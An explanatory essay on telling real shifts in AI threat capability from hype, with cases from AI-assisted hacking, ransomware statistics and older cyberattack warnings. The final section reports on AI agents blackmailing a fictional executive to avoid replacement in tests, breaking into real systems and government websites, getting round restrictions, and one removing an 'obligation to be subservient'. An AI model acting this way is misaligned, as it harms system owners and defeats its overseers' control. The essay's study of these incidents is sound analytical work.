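# How to tell real capability shifts from hype in claims about AI threats

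## What counts as a capability shift

Threat claims are public statements that artificial intelligence (AI) has made, or will soon make, some harm possible, easier or more common. They cover hacking, biological weapons, disinformation and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some have been right, some described an old technique that had become cheaper, and some were wrong. The three kinds are hard to tell apart, partly because words like "capability" can mean several things. Two statements from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises the country on computer security, illustrate the problem.

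On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion with little human direction. But the agency also said that the attackers were exploiting no weakness that was "new or novel", and that their tools gave them "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

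A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh. Two OpenAI models had just broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built without planting any way in. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, KBY Technologies' news report on the post, the NCSC told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

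The NCSC's view had not changed in the seven days between the two headlines. In November it described criminals using cheap, widely available models against organisations that had neglected basic security. In December it described what the strongest models could do in a test on a network with no security team watching, after AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. The NCSC warned against taking the December result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

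The NCSC used "capability" in two senses even within its November post. It said that the frameworks offered no new capability, and also that they contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because the frameworks do nothing that a skilled human intruder couldn't do, but an attacker who has one works faster, searches more thoroughly and pays less.

### Four questions inside one claim

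Most threat claims run together some or all of these:

- Can it be done at all?
- Who can do it, how fast and at what price?
- Is anyone doing it?
- Is harm rising?

Whether something can be done at all depends on who is doing it. Human experts have broken into well-defended networks for decades, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new part was that models compromised a more secure network "without human help". One good demonstration can show that models have a capability, but it is much harder to show that they lack one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers stopped too early. When AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, it let the model process up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

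Who can carry out an attack depends on how much money, time and skill it takes. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that this was where AI had changed hacking most. It found that mid-level groups had gained the most, because they were competent enough to check a model's output but had been short of staff and time. Beginners gained less, since they often could not spot the errors in AI-written code. The paper describes a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies by a skilled intruder working alone, who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers but still directed every stage.

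Incident reports can show whether anyone is using a capability, but a capability can exist for a long time without leading to any reports. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to about 50 trusted organisations, so for a time what AI could do had changed much more than what people were doing with it.

People care most about harm, but it has the messiest evidence. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *NCSC*, a trade-press summary of the agency's annual review. That increase came before Mythos Preview or either Astra model existed. At a conference in 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the number as "fairly steady", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* reports. The series is a poor measure of AI's progress, whether it rises or holds steady.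 It also counts attacks by hostile states, which have their own reasons to speed up or slow down.

The answers also go out of date at different rates, and an honest "not yet observed" can do so within weeks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at a record pace, yet officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise, which it said had begun in September.

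### Shift, democratization, adoption, hype

A capability shift, or discontinuity, is a jump in what can be done at all, well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. For example, before X-ray photography arrived in 1895, no doctor could look at a broken bone without opening the skin, at any price. The atomic bomb is the standard example among weapons.

Democratization means that existing techniques become cheaper, faster or usable by less skilled people. Drivers could always cross an unfamiliar city with a map and some practice, but satellite navigation let nearly anyone do it straight away. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, describes each wave of computing since the 1970s as extending both what is automated and who can use it. The first corresponds to a capability shift and the second to democratization. The same event can be both, depending on what is measured. A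 model that breaks into a hardened network unaided is a shift in what machines can do, but if criminals get hold of it, its main effect on the world will be to let more people carry out expert hacking.

Adoption means that real attackers or users have started using a capability, not just that it works in a test. Engineers had working video telephones in the 1960s, but most office workers only began making video calls every day in 2020.

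Hype is a claim that gives a stronger answer to one of the four questions than the evidence supports. Around 2010, television makers promised that 3D sets would become standard in living rooms. The sets worked, but hardly anyone wanted them, so the claim about feasibility was true and the claim about adoption was hype. Whether something is hype is therefore a question about a particular claim, not a whole technology, and a claim can be sound on one question and inflated on another. A claim can also understate a threat, as when someone concludes that there is nothing to worry about because no new technique is involved.

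### Why cheaper can be worse

That last inference is wrong, as simple arithmetic with invented figures shows. Suppose an extortion gang breaks into companies by a well-known method. Each attempt costs $2,000 in skilled labour and one in 50 works, so each success costs the gang $100,000, and it targets only firms that would pay more than that. If there are 1,000 such firms and they would pay $200,000 on average, one attempt on each yields 20 victims and $4 million.

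Now software cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, while the method and the success rate stay the same. Each success costs $10,000, so it becomes profitable to attack another 19,000 smaller firms, which would pay $20,000 on average. One attempt on each of the 20,000 firms yields 400 victims and $11.6 million. The tenfold fall in cost produces twenty times as many victims and nearly three times the losses, yet an investigator who examined every break-in would find no new methods.

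The gang could also spend its savings on persistence. If attempts are independent, ten tries at one firm raise the chance of getting in from 2% to about 18%. (They aren't quite independent, since a locked door tends to stay locked, so 18% is on the generous side.)

Attacking the smaller firms had not been worth anyone's time, which protected them regardless of their security, and they lost that protection. Horne likewise said in November that Britain faced more attacks "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without changing their goals much.

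Cheaper break-ins matter only where the cost of breaking in was holding attackers back. If the gang is mainly limited by negotiating with victims and laundering the money, a tenfold cut in the cost of intrusion will barely help it. But where cost is the main limit, the effects can be enormous. Makrehchi counts the collapse in copying costs brought by the printing press among the causes of the Reformation, even though a scribe could have copied by hand anything the press printed.

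### A steady trend that looks like a break

The opposite mistake is to see a jump in test results and assume the underlying ability jumped too. AISI's earlier test network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Before April 2026 no publicly released model had finished it, and then Mythos Preview did. On a chart that records only whether a model finished, that looks like a sudden jump in ability.

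Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps in a row, any error ends the attempt, and each new release makes half as many errors as the one before. If the chance of an error at each step is *e*, the chance of finishing is (1 − *e*)³². If each attempt costs $100 in computing, the average cost of one finished attack is $100 divided by the chance of finishing.

| Release | Chance of error at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average cost per finished attack |
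|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.08% | $126,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.4% | $2,900 |
| 3 | 5% | 19% | $520 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 44% | $225 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 67% | $150 |

The error rate halves with each release, but a tester who runs each release ten times and counts finished attacks will typically see none, none, two, four and seven. Adoption can look even more abrupt. A criminal who can hire a person to do the same job for $1,000 has no reason to use releases 1 and 2, but good reason to switch at release 3. To outsiders, AI-run attacks seem to appear suddenly between releases 2 and 3, even though the error rate halved there just as it did between the other releases.

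A real capability shift would look different in the error column. The rate might fall from 10% to 1.25% in a single release, skipping two steps of the trend. The count of finished attacks would then go from none to seven, which is dramatic, but it would not by itself tell anyone whether the trend had broken or merely crossed a line. That takes a graded measure, and AISI used one for The Last Ones: it charted how far along the attack each model got, with the main milestones marked. (Real models can often recover from a mistake, so the table is too harsh on them. A more forgiving version would change the numbers and keep the general shape.)

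Still, a steady trend isn't reassuring. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip calls the pattern a "dangerous threshold effect". For years people could dismiss the risk by saying that the evidence was only benchmarks, or that nobody had shown real-world impact, and this sounded defensible until it suddenly didn't. Foxphilip adds that even if Mythos Preview was on trend, that mostly shows how steep the trend is. People do at least get some warning from a steady trend. They could have anticipated release 3 from the error column, but not from the count of finished attacks.

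### Who makes the claims

Six groups make most threat claims, and they tend to answer different questions. Laboratories, the companies that train the strongest models, mostly describe what is possible. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in offensive cyber capability, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability on its own scale. Security vendors sell protection and see their customers' incidents, so they usually count attacks. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries from 2024 to 2025. CSIS points out that most of those attacks used existing tactics, so the figure is evidence of adoption rather than of a new danger.

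Government agencies answer all four questions, sometimes in one document, and they also forecast. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of AI's transformation of hacking and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Academics more often ask whether AI breaks with the history of technology at all, as Makrehchi does. Journalists report everyone else's claims to the public and have to shorten them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest of twelve successful runs. The article gives the median, 15.4 hours, further down.

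Sceptics' claims need the same sorting. Some said small open models could do similar things to Mythos Preview with the right setup, which is a claim about what was already possible. CSIS, which was partly sceptical, judged in spring 2026 that AI was making old attacks faster and cheaper without changing their nature. That judgement about technique held up, and the NCSC was still saying the same in November. CSIS also judged that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational", but that judgement about adoption lasted about half a year. By November, organisations in several sectors were telling the NCSC about incidents involving agentic frameworks.

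## Checking the claim and its source

Many threat claims fall apart as soon as somebody reads the document they came from. That makes the source the cheapest thing to check, and the reader can do it before comparing the claim with past trends or with what people could already do. It takes five steps:

1. Find the original document, not the coverage of it.
2. Restate the claim in one sentence that could turn out to be false: who did what, when, and how many out of how many.
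3. Find out what the author counted, and what got a case into the count.
4. Ask what the author was in a position to observe.
5. Ask who gains if people believe the claim, and who gains if they don't.

The question about gain comes last because people who start with it tend to skip the other questions. Two claims from 2025 show how the steps work.

### Four-fifths of all ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. In September 2025 Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported that AI had powered 80.83% of 2,800 ransomware incidents, and added that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar inverted the figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. Yeo & Yeo, an American accounting firm, extended the claim to all malware in a blog post titled *80% of Malware Is Powered by AI*, and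 then to "most of today's cyberattacks".

All of this goes back to *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, a cyber risk management company.

The second step, restating the claim, is awkward here because the paper contains at least two versions of it. In the summary, AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" of 2023 and 2024. In the analysis, 80.83% of incidents in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Only the wording in the analysis describes something the authors counted. A checkable version is that, of 2,811 recorded ransomware incidents, 2,272 were the work of gangs that used AI for something. This is a claim about gangs, and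 the method counts all of a gang's attacks, whether or not AI was used in each one.

The paper's numbers confirm that it classified gangs rather than individual incidents. It named eight gangs as "AI-enabled", and their incidents add up to exactly 2,272. Labeling LockBit, the biggest gang, decided 815 cases at once, and without that label the share falls from 81% to 52%. For Akira, which contributed 314 incidents, the paper cited a web page whose title described the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a prediction, and the paper used it to classify attacks from 2024.

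The denominator is stranger still. A later table in the paper lists ten gangs year by year, and their incidents for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. So the "total recorded ransomware events" seem to be those of ten gangs, not of all ransomware. The 80.83% is then the share that eight gangs had among ten, and no gang outside the ten could have lowered it. (The table's heading calls all ten gangs "AI associated", which would make the answer 100%.)

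The same table makes a simple comparison possible, which the authors did not draw:

| Recorded incidents | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gangs labelled "AI-enabled" | 2,262 | 2,272 | +0.4% |
| The other two, Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 | +10% |
| All ten | 2,751 | 2,811 | +2% |
| Share of the eight | 82.2% | 80.8% | |

Siegel and colleagues described a "dramatic surge" in attacks and said AI was making gangs faster and more efficient. In their data, the gangs with the AI label barely grew, and their share fell. Two gangs are a poor comparison group, so the table doesn't show that AI slows criminals down, but it doesn't support the claim that AI speeds them up either.

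A list of incidents shows who attacked whom, but not whether a gang member asked a chatbot to write an email or repair some code. To find that out, an investigator needs the attacker's files, conversations or machines, or the records of the company that runs the chatbot.

### The critics and MIT's response

Two security researchers who track ransomware gangs publicly criticized the paper that autumn. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it described nearly every major gang as an AI user "without any evidence". Marcus Hutchins wrote on LinkedIn that the paper's definition amounted to using AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the authors never explained how they had established even that. He added that several gangs they cited had died out before 2023.

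The missing definition directly undermines the 80% figure. The objection about defunct gangs does not, because those gangs appeared only as illustrations and none was among the eight gangs whose incidents made up the total. The illustrations do show how carelessly Siegel and colleagues used the word "AI". They cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware that spread around the world in 2017, as examples of "AI-powered" attacks, and said a much older strain called Emotet had "AI-like features". Beaumont pointed out that Emotet had not existed for years.

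MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The 80% figure was no longer among them, and the call for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with publishing a figure to two decimal places.

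The school had also run its own article on the paper, under the headline "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. That article is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), with an editor's note that the references to the paper have been removed. In May 2026 the note still described the paper as "being updated". The Yeo & Yeo post was also still online in 2026 with the original claim in its headline. Someone who read the number there would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

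In January 2026 the same MIT centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project called CyGENT. One of its aims is to "distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones", according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026). This is sensible work that should have come before the 80% figure.

### PromptLock

The second claim came from a much more careful company, but it still misled people. On the morning of 26 August 2025, Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, found a kind of file he had never seen before. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025) reports that ESET announced the discovery later that day. The file, which ESET named PromptLock, was ransomware that used a language model to write some of its own instructions while it ran.

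The original document, ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), gave the most important caveat in its second paragraph. PromptLock "was not spotted in actual attacks", and ESET thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The next day, ESET (2025) issued a press release that dropped "known" from the headline and described "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate". The release kept the caveat but called the threat "very real" in the same sentence.

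The coverage left out the caveat. On 27 August, Witts (2025) wrote in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had found the ransomware "in the wild", the security industry's term for malware that attackers are using on real victims. ESET had written the opposite in its post.

A team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, led by the professor Ramesh Karri, had written the file. During final testing they uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, ESET had known only that the uploader was in the United States. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned the file's origin two days after announcing its discovery. ESET's correction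 is dated 3 September, eight days after the announcement. In it the company stood by its finding that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

Somebody had built ransomware that a language model directs, and this was true whoever had built it. Criminals were not attacking people with it, and ESET had not claimed that they were. ESET could examine the file but could not see who wrote it, why, or whether it had any victims. That evidence supports a claim that such ransomware is feasible, but not a claim that criminals have adopted it.

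The NYU researchers stated the limits of their feasibility claim in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the paper behind the prototype. They wrote that they had aimed at "end-to-end feasibility under controlled conditions" and had left out several things a real intrusion would need. The prototype does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

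Corrections often don't spread as far as the original claim. CyberScoop's report on the true authorship repeated that ESET had claimed a discovery "in the wild". Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told the site that this presentation "really made coverage widespread", and he called the upload a stroke of luck. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that collects news of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor has an entry on PromptLock, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which states that it caused no actual harm. Anyone who counts the entries without reading them will count a university project as an attack. CyGENT will need to avoid the same mistake, since VirusTotal is one of its main data sources.

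Further down, CyberScoop's article also contained much better evidence of adoption. Anthropic had reported in the same month that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That case involved real victims, though it was not described as a "first".

### Who gains, and who can see

Everyone in these two stories had something to gain. ESET sells protection against malware. Safe Security sells risk management, and Siegel and colleagues recommended automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk as one remedy, citing a post on Safe Security's blog. The MIT centre has corporate members, whom it tries to attract with research on current threats. The NYU researchers got attention for their work. Laboratories gain prestige when they describe a model as dangerous, and some people suspected this motive behind Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview.

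The critics had interests too. A researcher who mocks a bad paper wins an audience, as a company does with an alarming announcement, and a reputation for scepticism is awkward to give up when the facts change. Firms that sell conventional defences profit from the message that only the basics matter. None of this is a reason to think that Beaumont or Hutchins argued in bad faith. Hutchins's broader complaint, that technology companies disguise marketing as academic research, fairly describes the risk in a paper that a vendor's staff co-wrote and that carries a university's name.

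Discarding every interested party would often mean losing the only people with the data. Only Anthropic could search Claude's records for a criminal's sessions. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an intruder running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against commercial defences. The intruder later used the results to deploy ransomware, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). No university or newspaper could have seen this activity. Sophos also wrote that the agents had cut weeks of work to days, but that the techniques were not new. Playing down a threat's novelty goes somewhat against a security seller's interest, so that part of the account deserves extra trust.

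The critics also relied on private knowledge. Beaumont said that he monitored many of the gangs, and Hutchins said that he tracked many of them in his day job and could testify that they did not use AI. That is hard to know, as the 80% was, because someone who tracks a gang's software and victims will not see all of its members' chatbot use. Beaumont also cited the records of firms that clean up after break-ins, which list stolen passwords and unpatched devices as the usual ways in. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces the passage where he does so. The records are good evidence about how intruders enter, but they don't show whether AI wrote the message that tricked someone into giving up a password. Beaumont's conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" went further than this evidence, and the Sophos case made it out of date within months.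 That case doesn't support the 80% figure, though, because it involved one intruder in 2026 and the figure described incidents in 2024.

A claim deserves less weight when its author has a conflict of interest, because the author might well have published it even if it were false. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 possible alarming claims are true. Neutral researchers would publish 60% of the true ones and 6% of the false ones, or 12 true claims and about 5 false ones, so a claim from them has a 71% chance of being right. A company that profits from alarm would publish 90% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones, or 18 true and 36 false, so its claim has a 33% chance of being right.

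The company's interest therefore removes most of the claim's force. But the announcement still raises the reader's estimate a little, from 20% to 33%. The interest would count as evidence against the claim only if the company were keener to publish false alarms than true ones, which is rare, because true ones sell just as well and are less embarrassing later. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who would have issued a denial either way.

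Evidence that anyone can check doesn't depend on who supplied it. For example, anyone can add up the ten gangs' incidents and get 2,811. Private data is much better evidence that something happened than of how common it is. One well-documented intrusion is enough to show that something has happened, but a percentage depends on all the cases the company left out, which outsiders cannot see.

### Warning signs

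Any of these should send a reader back to the original document before repeating a claim:

- Nobody defines "AI-powered". A useful test is whether the claim would count a gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note.
- There is a percentage but no clear denominator. "80% of attacks" needs a list of attacks, a period, and a reason to think that the list resembles the rest.
- There is no comparison group. Siegel and colleagues also wrote that "AI-generated phishing emails" (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) had risen by over 1,000% since 2022. The headline of the press release they cited, from the email-security company SlashNext, announced a 1,265% rise in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That is a count before and after a date, with nothing to separate AI from the other things that changed in the meantime.
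- The verbs are conditional. "Could", "may" and "poised to" belong to forecasts. ESET's press release warned that such threats "could severely complicate detection" if criminals built them properly, which is reasonable as a forecast and no evidence that anyone had.

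## How often past warnings came true

A claim may be wrong even if its source passes a check. Before weighing the evidence for it, a reader can ask how often similar claims have come true. That frequency is the base rate, and the past claims used to calculate it are the reference class.

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks but finished only two of the last ten on time. Even if the plan looks excellent, a 20% chance of finishing on time is a better starting estimate than one based on the plan. It helps to write the estimate down before looking at the new evidence, because people who have just read a frightening report remember the warnings that came true, while a debunking reminds them of false alarms.

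Rates from small classes need a correction. If three warnings of some kind have all failed, 0% is too confident an estimate for the fourth. A common correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *s* successes in *n* cases give a rate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Zero out of three then becomes one in five, or 20%.

For claims about AI-enabled hacking, the obvious class is earlier warnings about computer attacks, which go back more than forty years.

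### The electronic Pearl Harbor

American officials have long warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks on the scale of Japan's 1941 raid on the US fleet. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the idea to 1991. In 1995 Ronald Gove of the defence contractor SAIC thought that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to Elon University's archive of early internet predictions. In 1997 the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told senators that they faced "the possibility of an electronic Pearl Harbor", and two years later he told a closed committee session that "We are in cyberwar", according to The Washington Times (2011).

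A similar warning concerned cyberterrorism. *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace* (Christensen, 1999) reported the fears of Richard Clarke, the White House's terrorism chief, and described a scenario in which blackouts hit four big cities and an airliner crashed in Kansas.

Most of these warnings are too vague to score, but one from 2012 is specific enough. Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, warned of an attack that would "cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and would "paralyze and shock the nation". By December 2026, no known cyberattack had done that to the United States, and there was no confirmed case of terrorists killing anyone by hacking. Cyberattacks elsewhere did have some of these effects. The Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, and in December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers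 for a few hours.

*An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, George Smith's 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, showed that the early evidence was weak. Hundreds of news stories and reports had repeated the claim that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received reports of about 500 incidents, assumed that people reported only 0.2% of them, and multiplied by 500. The investigator who had led the best-known Pentagon hacking case called the figure bogus because it included users' own mistakes and harmless queries. Smith also pointed out that a 1997 report urging the government to spend $580 million on the problem had as a main author an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security. Gove's 1995 warning also came from SAIC.

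Smith, a sceptic, also made a forecast that failed. He wrote that viruses had not "shown any utility as weapons" and thought that a military team would struggle to do much better. But Stuxnet did work as a weapon, and NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Smith was right to warn that a virus would probably hit its maker's friends too. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies all over the world, some of them Russian.

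Tom Johansmeyer used the same history to argue against AI warnings in *AI and Cyber* (2025), a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He began with the 1993 claim by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts at the research organisation RAND, that "Cyberwar is coming!", and noted that Russia's cyber operations in its war on Ukraine had been disappointing. He expected fears about AI to follow the same path and thought AI was unlikely to change the balance. His base rate is fair for claims of national catastrophe but was less reliable for ordinary crime, where the NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-enabled attacks came the following year.

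Warnings can also change what they predict. According to Stone's *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command*, Panetta's speech helped to shape the mission of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation. If better defences prevented an attack, the warning was useful, but it is still counted as a failed prediction. People argue about the Y2K warnings for the same reason.

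### SATAN, 1995

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for security holes. Newspapers had feared the release. *Quotes about SATAN*, a page on Farmer's website, shows that the Oakland Tribune likened the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses" and that the San Jose Mercury used a comparison to rocket launchers.

SATAN is a clear early case of democratization. Every flaw it looked for was already public, but The Independent explained at the time that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. The program gave that information to anyone who could run it, so the newspapers' reasoning about who could attack was sound.

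The expected surge in break-ins didn't come, at least not in 1995. Incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports from across the internet, rose 75% in 1994, to 2,341, but only 3% in 1995, to 2,412 (*CERT Coordination Center Statistics*). Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, rebuilt the same records case by case and found a slight fall in 1995. Scanners such as SATAN appear in 2.6% of his 4,299 incidents from 1989 to 1995. That understates their use, because only 18% of the records mention any tool, but even among those, about one in seven mentions a scanner.

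CERT/CC gave other explanations for the slowdown. New response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were handling repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognising when several reports described the same incident. The number of reported incidents therefore depends on how incidents are reported as well as on how many attacks occur.

Two days after the release, Christopher Klaus wrote on a security mailing list that the internet had survived "another mega hype negative story", and ended his message by promoting his rival scanner. Bicknell (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, agreed that the alarm was hype but disputed Klaus's reasons one by one. For example, Klaus thought the program was too bulky for hackers, and Bicknell replied that every computer science undergraduate at his university had an account on a machine that could run it. Bicknell was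 more worried that people would add new modules until unskilled users could scan for anything.

Bicknell also expected that within a week administrators would fix the holes SATAN looked for on almost every machine. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports a late-1996 survey of about 2,200 systems. Nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, which included banks, federal institutions and newspapers, had serious potential weaknesses, about twice the rate of randomly chosen sites. Attackers therefore had both a tool and vulnerable targets, but they probably lacked a reason to attack, since there was little money to steal online in 1995. That changed over the next decade, and unskilled criminals using ready-made kits became an ordinary part of computer crime.

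### The worms that did arrive

In 1984 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, showed by experiment that self-copying programs could spread quickly through shared computer systems. On 2 November 1988 another graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. By the usual estimate it disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, although it could infect only two makes of computer running versions of the Unix operating system. Specialists already knew that Unix had security weaknesses, but the scale of the break-ins surprised almost everyone.

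In 2001 Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at Berkeley, warned that a well-designed worm could infect every vulnerable machine on the internet within about fifteen minutes. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the machines vulnerable to it, at least 75,000, in about ten minutes. It knocked out cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre in Washington State. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited six months earlier.

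The warnings before WannaCry were even clearer. The US National Security Agency had developed an exploit for a flaw in Windows, and an anonymous group leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and that spring NHS Digital, which ran computer services for England's health system, sent hospitals alerts telling them to install it, but many didn't. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

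The people who predicted these worms described a mechanism or a specific flaw and what it would allow, and their predictions came true within weeks or a few years. None of them spoke of a Pearl Harbor, as Panetta did. Their warnings were much duller than his, which is one reason fewer people remember them.

### Agents that overstepped

The most recent warnings with a partly known outcome concern AI agents. Researchers had argued for years that agents might act against their instructions. In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model in a simulated company, where the model learned that it might be replaced. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair, and manipulation or similar misconduct appeared in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The testers had designed the scenarios to provoke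 such behaviour, so the results are evidence that models can act this way under pressure, but only weak evidence that they would do so in real use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

Later incidents were not staged. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical", and it took months to discover or disclose them.

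The companies mostly blamed circumstances for the summer's cases. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* summarises their explanation that small operational mistakes had given agents internet access, and that tasks that were too hard or impossible had driven them to "cheat". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* gives the strongest support for the first part. Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In those runs the models attacked real targets that they took for practice ones. Those runs shouldn't count towards the warning, because they show a failure of containment rather than disobedience.

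The second part is less of an excuse. An agent that breaks the rules when its task is impossible is doing roughly what the warnings described, and ordinary users often set impossible tasks. Anthropic's October report also covered more than mistaken tests. Its models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and got around restrictions on public data (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged these episodes less severe than earlier ones.

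The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, describes the same report in harsher words. "Unintended" refers to what Anthropic wanted, while "tried to break into" refers to what the agents did. Both are defensible, but readers who see only one will score the warning differently depending on which they see.

The warnings are harder to score on motive. The 2025 tests were about models protecting themselves, while the 2026 incidents are mostly explained as agents trying too hard to finish a job. At least one incident doesn't fit that explanation well. In September OpenAI reported an agent that had removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

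The number of cases is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. September's six reports were the first under a new disclosure framework, so the total would have risen even if the agents had behaved as before. No US law required OpenAI to publish anything, although the EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI had not disclosed a case in which agents made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's later explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

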